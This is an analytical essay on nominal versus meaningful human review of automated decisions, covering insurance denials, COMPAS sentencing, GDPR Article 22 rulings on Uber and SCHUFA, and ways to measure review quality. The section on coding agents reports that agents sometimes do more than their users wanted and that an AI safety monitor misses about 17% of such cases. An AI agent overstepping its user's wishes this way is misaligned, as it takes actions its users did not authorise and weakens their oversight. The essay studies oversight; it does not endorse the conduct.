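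The state already barred anyone but a licensed professional from denying care as medically unnecessary, and Cigna's defense was that its doctors made the denials. The act improves on that rule mainly by describing what the doctor must consider, much as the state's privacy rules do for people who review automated decisions. Signing 50 denials in 10 seconds would plainly violate the act. A doctor who glanced at each file for a minute would be a harder case, because the act sets no minimum time.

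It probably wouldn't help people like the UnitedHealth plaintiffs either. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, which is why Tunheim dismissed most of their claims.

### State v. Loomis

Judges have far more independence than an insurer's medical directors and are not scored on speed, but in *State v. Loomis* they lacked information. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from a program called COMPAS that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because he could not challenge the scores. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret, so neither he nor the judge could see how the program weighed his answers.

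In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence given by a judge who had seen the defendant's COMPAS scores. The court was satisfied that the judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the scores. It ruled that judges could consider them if they used their own discretion, but could not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written list of concerns about COMPAS to accompany the scores.

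Green argues that this reasoning undermines itself. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use a score that may only support the sentence a judge would have chosen anyway. The court praised the scores as reliable but warned that they could be biased, and left each judge to work out what to do about that.

A partial answer to Green is that a score could help a judge choose a treatment program or supervision terms without affecting the length of a prison sentence. But the evidence Green cites suggests that judges do not keep these questions separate. In simulated cases, people who saw a risk score, including judges, gave risk more weight relative to other considerations.

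Reviewers who exercise real discretion are not much of a safeguard against a bad score either. Green cites studies from several US jurisdictions in which judges' discretion often made the outcome worse. The judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

### Coding agents and the approve button

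Developers of AI agents can measure how often people approve their products' requests, and some have published the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it asks the user for permission before changing a file or running most commands, which is a strict form of human-in-the-loop oversight. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests.

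That figure, like a loan officer's 98% agreement with a scoring program, does not prove that people had stopped paying attention. Most requests are harmless, such as running a test. If 7 of every 100 requests were risky, a user who refused exactly those 7 would approve 93% of requests, and so would a user who refused 7 at random and let almost all the risky ones through.

The same problem affects the EU and UK guidance on rubber-stamping, under which a decision can count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the program very often. Green objects that this treats overrides as a sign of quality. He argues that if people must often overrule a program, its owner should improve it or stop using it. A quota of overrides would be even worse for an accurate program, because reviewers would have to reject good answers to meet it.

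Anthropic nevertheless concluded that its users had "approval fatigue". It first restricted the files and network connections that the agent could reach, so that the agent could do more without asking. In the company's own use, this cut permission requests by 84%. It then added an optional mode in which another AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. In a small test on real cases where an agent had done more than its user wanted, that model missed about 17%. Without a matching figure for tired users, it is hard to say whether the model reviews better than they do.

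Anthropic's data also suggest that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

A company selling loan-decision software might reach the same conclusion about its customers' loan officers, but it would have less freedom to act on it. If a second program replaced the officers' approvals, the decisions would count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if that program caught more mistakes. Limiting what the software may do would be easier to reconcile with the law. For example, a lender could let the program approve small loans by itself but never refuse one.

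### Taking credit and avoiding blame

Nominal review is a bigger problem when people mistake it for real review. Green's second argument is that a rule requiring human oversight makes a flawed program look safe. Such a rule lets vendors and agencies "have it both ways", promoting a program as better than people and answering criticism by pointing to the person who checks it.

His example is Austria's public employment service, which used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The service praised the algorithm for its objectivity and precision. When the public objected, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. Both descriptions can be true, but together they make the program very hard to criticize, because its successes can be credited to the algorithm and its errors blamed on the staff who should have caught them.

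The argument also shifts blame onto the people who use the technology. In the first known American case of its kind, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition program wrongly matched him to a suspect. Representatives of all three companies behind the technology blamed the way the police had investigated. The police chief agreed, telling *60 Minutes* that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and said that the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

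The chief had a point. He had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and any detective who knew that should have treated a match as a weak lead. But his department had chosen to use such a program in a city where most residents are Black, although researchers had found that this kind of software was less accurate on Black faces. It was also predictable that officers would trust the matches too much. Green cites a study in which London police judged a live system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

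The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, a human operator with little control over a system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the people who built it. She developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for which the operators took much of the blame.

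The term fits Detroit better than it fits the insurance cases. The patients sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, not the doctors who signed the denials, and both companies have defended their doctors rather than blamed them. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, says the lawsuit mischaracterizes the work of its "experienced and compassionate clinicians", according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. An employer that depends on its reviewers' signatures has a reason to defend the reviewers, at least until a court decides that the signatures did not reflect real review.

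### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) names the marketing practice of using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make an AI system sound safe without disclosing what the person does. The analogy is with greenwashing, which is making a product sound better for the environment than it is.

Wilson and colleagues object to the word "loop." Engineers first used it for machines such as remotely operated robots, where sensors send information to a human controller and the controller sends instructions back. A program that scores a loan application has no such loop, because information goes in and a decision comes out. In ordinary speech, being "in the loop" also means only being kept informed, so a company can truthfully use the phrase about an employee who sees the results and never changes them. Wilson and colleagues also point out that people rarely apply the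 phrase to the person the decision affects.

They propose asking whether the person helps train the system or make decisions with it, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect. They consider a claim of human involvement likely to be humanwashing if the person takes part in decisions with no evident effect.

Those are good questions to ask a vendor, but the conclusion is a little hasty. A company may have no evidence because it never looked, and its reviewers may still be catching mistakes. Programmers who know that a doctor will read the output may also build the software more carefully, which a count of overrides would not show. Still, a company that advertises human review should be able to show what the review achieves, and Cigna or UnitedHealth would only need to check its own records.

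### What a named person is worth

Even a weak reviewer can help the person affected by a decision. Unlike software, a doctor who signs a denial has a professional license to lose. The patient can write to that doctor, and a regulator can question them. The signatures also helped expose Cigna, because its records listed how many cases each medical director had handled, and reporters could compare those numbers with the hours in a working day.

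This kind of accountability is only fair if the person could have decided otherwise. A doctor who signs 60,000 denials in a month cannot know whether each one is right, and punishing that doctor for one mistaken denial would leave the system that produced it unchanged. It would make more sense to hold the executive who approved the process responsible for how the whole system performs, and the doctor responsible for the cases he or she had time to read.

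Patients have also gone to court to enforce the promise of a human decision. The contract claims against UnitedHealth survived only because its plan documents said that staff and physicians would decide, and one of the surviving claims against Cigna rests on similar wording. Either company could delete the promise from future documents, and patients would then have to rely on regulators, or on laws like California's, to make sure a doctor reads the file.

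## Legal tests and other ways to make oversight effective

Courts deciding whether a person really reviewed a decision rarely have evidence as clear as Cigna's 1.2-second reviews. European judges have either required the company to explain what its reviewers did or asked how much the outcome depended on an automated score, regardless of who signed the decision. Companies can still get around both approaches, so some researchers would rather regulate the software or the organization that uses it than the reviewer.

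### The "token gesture" guidance

In October 2017 the EU's data protection authorities adopted joint guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The guidance warns against fabricated human involvement and requires human review to be more than a "token gesture". Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. California's three conditions for human involvement largely overlap with these requirements.

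A lender can prove authority with a job description and competence with training records. Proving that an officer considered the data is harder, because it takes a log of which documents the officer opened, or written reasons that mention information the program did not have. Under the guidance, organizations should also use the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of data to record how far people take part in a decision, and at what stage. But the assessment describes what the lender expects its officers to do, which may differ from what an officer with 400 files a day does.

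### Uber's fraud team

Uber used software with dozens of rules to detect fraud by its drivers. Four drivers sued after Uber closed their accounts. Uber said that the software only flagged possible fraud, and that two employees on its risk team then investigated each case under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted this explanation. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court found "meaningful human intervention" because Uber closed an account only if both employees agreed.

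On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had let these three drivers give their side. The court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. Turner (2023), a barrister, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

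The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible enough for the court. An interview is good evidence because it leaves a record and lets the reviewer learn something the software missed, as when a loan officer calls an applicant about a gap in income. But a scripted five-minute call could also satisfy a court, and a reviewer who never calls may still have studied the driver's trips carefully.

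Uber gave both courts much the same account. The first accepted its description of the procedure, while the second wanted to know what had happened in these drivers' cases. The second approach is better, because almost any company can describe a good procedure.

It also matters who has to produce the evidence. In the Uber case and two related ones, the appeal court held that drivers have a right to an explanation of the software's logic only if the decision was solely automated. If drivers had to prove this, they would need to know how Uber made the decision before they could get an explanation of it. The court avoided this problem by expecting Uber to show what its reviewers had done. Metikoš criticizes the court's narrow reading and prefers that of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation although the decision was not fully automated.

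The company must tell drivers who do have the right which factors it considered and how much each counted, at an aggregate level. The court also ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers had asked about its "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", according to WageIndicator. Both companies argued that answering would expose trade secrets, but the court held that this did not justify withholding everything. That October, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

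A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers suspected of fraud, or suspended or removed drivers with low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

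The fine is a strong warning to companies that use no reviewers, but a weaker one to companies whose reviewers simply click "approve." The 2023 ruling gives companies reason not to rely on such nominal sign-off for protection, even if the fine alone might lead a cynical company to do so.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the courts call OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only sent information to its partners, who made the decisions. SCHUFA was using the augmentation claim to argue that it only assisted and that the lender was responsible for the decision.

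The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that defense on December 7, 2023. Under CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. The court reached this conclusion by going through the three conditions of Article 22:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
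2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and nobody disputed that a machine did it.
3. **The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

The court worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless one of its exceptions applies and the person has safeguards, such as the right to contest the result. The case then went back to the German court, which had to establish whether the score had played a determining role, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains.

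To show that it does not draw strongly on a score, a lender would need to point to applicants it approved despite a low score and give its reasons. The obvious starting point would be the share of low-scoring applicants it refuses. That share is easier to check than an officer's reasoning, and merely phoning applicants before refusing them would not change it.

One problem with the test is that a very accurate score will agree with careful officers nearly all the time, even if they would have reached the same decisions without it. Another is that the credit agency cannot see how its customers use the score, which may be decisive at one bank and minor at another. EU governments ran into the same difficulty when they tried to exempt "purely accessory" AI systems from the AI Act. An agency could also protect itself by making lenders promise not to rely heavily on its scores, but perhaps nobody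 would check whether they kept the promise.

The ruling also concerned a company that calculated the scores itself. It might not cover a vendor that only licenses its program to a lender, which then runs the program on its own applicants. In that case the lender at least has the information that OQ's lender lacked.

### The UK and Dutch approaches

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. An organization therefore has to show what the person did and how much of the outcome came from the profile, which raises a question similar to the one in SCHUFA. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could make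 the definition stricter or looser without a new act.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already set much the same standard in its AI guidance as the EU authorities. It also wants reviewers to weigh and interpret each recommendation, not apply it routinely.

The act also lets British organizations make most significant decisions automatically without qualifying for one of the EU's three exceptions, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. A lender therefore has less reason to employ officers just to sign refusals, and an openly automated system with a good appeal process may serve applicants better than officers who only appear to decide. But an appeal only helps people who use it, and Cigna expected just 5% of its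 patients to appeal.

In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority worked on practical guidance and held a public consultation on what makes human intervention meaningful. The consultation covered the reviewer, the design of the software, the work process and the organization's management. Time pressure or a confusing screen can prevent even a competent reviewer from intervening effectively, so an employer would have to provide evidence about its staffing and interface as well as its training records. The authority also plans guidance on the right to an explanation, according to the law firm CMS.

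### What an organization can measure

None of these tests gives a number for how much review is enough. An organization can still measure several things that are relevant to whether its review is enough, though it can manipulate every one of them.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Leave files open on the screen, or report an average |
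| Workload | Too few staff hours for the number of cases | Count staff who mostly do other work |
| Override rate | Reviewers who never disagree with the software | Set a quota, or overrule it on trivial points |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Whether reviewers notice mistakes | Plant obvious errors, or warn staff about the test |
| Authority to change the outcome | Whether a reviewer's disagreement has any effect | Grant it on paper and punish staff who use it |

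A very short review time can prove that a review was nominal, but a long one doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about the file. Averages are especially misleading. An officer who spends 30 minutes on each of 10 applications and two seconds on each of 90 others averages about three minutes per application, which seems reasonable.

The override rate misleads in a different way because careful and random reviewers can have the same rate, as with the approval rate for coding agents. If a loan program is right 90% of the time, an officer who overrules 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000 raises accuracy to 95%, while one who overrules 50 at random lowers it to about 86%. A regulator would need to know which overrides were right, but a lender may never find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

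Planted errors avoid this problem because the employer knows the right answers. But measuring the catch rate precisely takes many of them. If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, the margin is still about 10 points. An officer who handles 20 applications a day sees about 4,400 a year. If the program is wrong once in 50 cases, 88 of them contain a real error, so planting 100 more would more than double the number of errors the officer sees. The officer would probably become more alert, and the test would overstate how well the officer catches real errors.

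A lender with ten officers could plant ten errors for each and get a reasonable estimate for the whole team, though not for any one officer. The team estimate is usually enough, because the question is whether the lender's review system works.

To measure how much officers rely on the score, a lender could hide it from them in a random sample of cases and compare their decisions with those they make when they see it. If officers refuse 30% of low-scoring applicants without the score and 95% with it, most of the refusals are due to the score. If the figures are 93% and 95%, the officers would mostly make the same decisions without it. This would answer the main objection to the SCHUFA test, though some decisions would take longer. The lender could cheat by choosing easy cases, so someone outside the department should draw the sample.

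The best test of a reviewer's authority is what happens after they disagree with the software. An investigator could check how often managers reversed a reviewer's override, and whether reviewers who frequently overrode the software had worse appraisals or lost bonuses. The court in the UnitedHealth case ordered the company to hand over records of this kind.

These figures are more useful as evidence than as legal minimums. If a law required three minutes per case, vendors would sell software that unlocked the "approve" button after three minutes. An inspector who can ask for any of the figures and compare them is much harder to prepare for.

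### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes "institutional oversight" for governments, under which an agency would have to publish a written case for an algorithm, and for any human oversight it plans, before using the algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited however well people supervised them. For other uses, the division of work between people and the algorithm would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green counts an algorithm as trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and if its code, training data and development are open to scrutiny.

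| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

In the two cells marked "mainly or only people", an algorithm could assist people if careful research showed that it improved their decisions. The agency would test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring both, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

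The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to publish their reports on surveillance technology and then get the council's approval. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a process like the one for new regulations, in which an agency invites public comments and answers them.

The testing would fill a gap, since in 2022 Green found no policy that required tests of people and algorithms together before adoption. The proposal would also make it harder for an agency's leaders to blame a caseworker for missing errors, since the leaders would have had to show beforehand that caseworkers could catch them.

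It would be slow, however, and delay is not always safe. When in doubt, Green would leave decisions to people, although he cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than officials. Software also changes, so a test of this year's model may reveal little about next year's. Public approval could itself become a formality if a council had to read dozens of technical reports. Private lenders do not answer to a city council, so a financial regulator would have to approve their algorithms instead, probably out of public view.

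The requirement to test people and software together is the best part of the proposal, and a legislature could adopt it without the rest.

### Scope rules based on the effect on people

A legislature could also cover any software that contributes to an important decision about someone, whatever the human's role. The EU's AI Act already does this for listed systems that profile people. Metikoš makes a similar argument about explanations. He says that people affected by a decision have an interest in knowing how an algorithm works if it played a crucial supporting role, even when a person made the final decision.

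This would remove the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, because the duties would be the same with or without one. It would also remove one incentive to add a real reviewer. A lender whose officers study every file would object, with some justification, to having the same duties as a lender with no officers. Businesses would also repeat their complaint that almost any software contributes to decisions.

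The second objection is easier to answer, since a law can list the decisions that matter, such as those on loans, jobs and benefits, and exclude spreadsheets used for anything else. To answer the first, a law could require every organization to give notice and an explanation, and reserve heavier duties for those without real review. Someone would still have to judge whether the review was real, but an organization that misjudged its own review would at least have told people that it used the software, so they could complain.

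Rules based on effect also suit decisions that nobody could review one by one. In the collective claim *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay for each ride and choosing which driver gets the ride. Even if the court agrees, having a person check each fare would take too long for waiting passengers. Drivers would gain more from a rule that made Uber explain the pay formula and test its effects on their earnings.

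### Liability for the maker or the user

Legislators could also let organizations decide how to oversee AI and make them pay for wrong decisions. A lender that had to compensate every wrongly refused applicant, even when an officer had signed the refusal, would have a reason to find out whether its officers catch errors. If they did not, it could remove them from the process. If the vendor had to share the cost, it would also have a reason to fix the program, which it knows best.

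Liability works poorly when few victims complain. Suppose a wrongful denial saves an insurer $135, Cigna's approximate saving on each denied nerve test, and only 5% of patients appeal, all successfully. If the insurer only has to pay those claims, it keeps the savings on the other 95%. Wrongful denials would be unprofitable only if the insurer also paid a penalty of more than $2,565, or 19 times the saving, on each successful appeal. Courts rarely award that much over a small bill, so regulators would have to impose fines or patients would have to sue as a group.

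A refused applicant also has trouble proving that a better review would have led to a loan. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability to address this, which included access to evidence about high-risk systems. Metikoš pointed out that the directive would have helped only after someone had suffered harm. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

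Heavy liability might also keep useful software off the market, especially if vendors had to pay for customers' misuse. It seems fairest to hold the vendor responsible for faults in the software and misleading claims about it, and the lender for workload, staffing and the choice to use the software. Green would not make staff completely immune, but he would consider whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

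### The Dagstuhl framework

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework for human oversight after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether a person took part. They argue that one reviewer is often not enough and describe at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's report while a developer watches for a gradual drop in the AI model's accuracy. A compliance officer could order the hospital to have the model retrained.

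Monitoring works only if the people responsible have the right information, are able to notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention works only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a practical action they can take in the time available. A loan officer with 72 seconds per file would not meet several of these conditions, even with full legal authority.

The framework includes a template in which an organization writes down who oversees what, which signals they watch and when they should step in. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Uber's argument that two employees had to agree therefore calls for caution, because two reviewers can be a weaker check than one if each assumes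 that the other has read the file.

The template will probably help organizations that want good oversight more than it helps regulators deal with those that don't, because a company can fill in a form as easily as it can hire someone to sign off. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that regulators will find it hard to test compliance, and that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI output quickly. Their four cases tested whether people could use the template and learn from it. Nobody has yet shown that organizations that use it harm fewer people.
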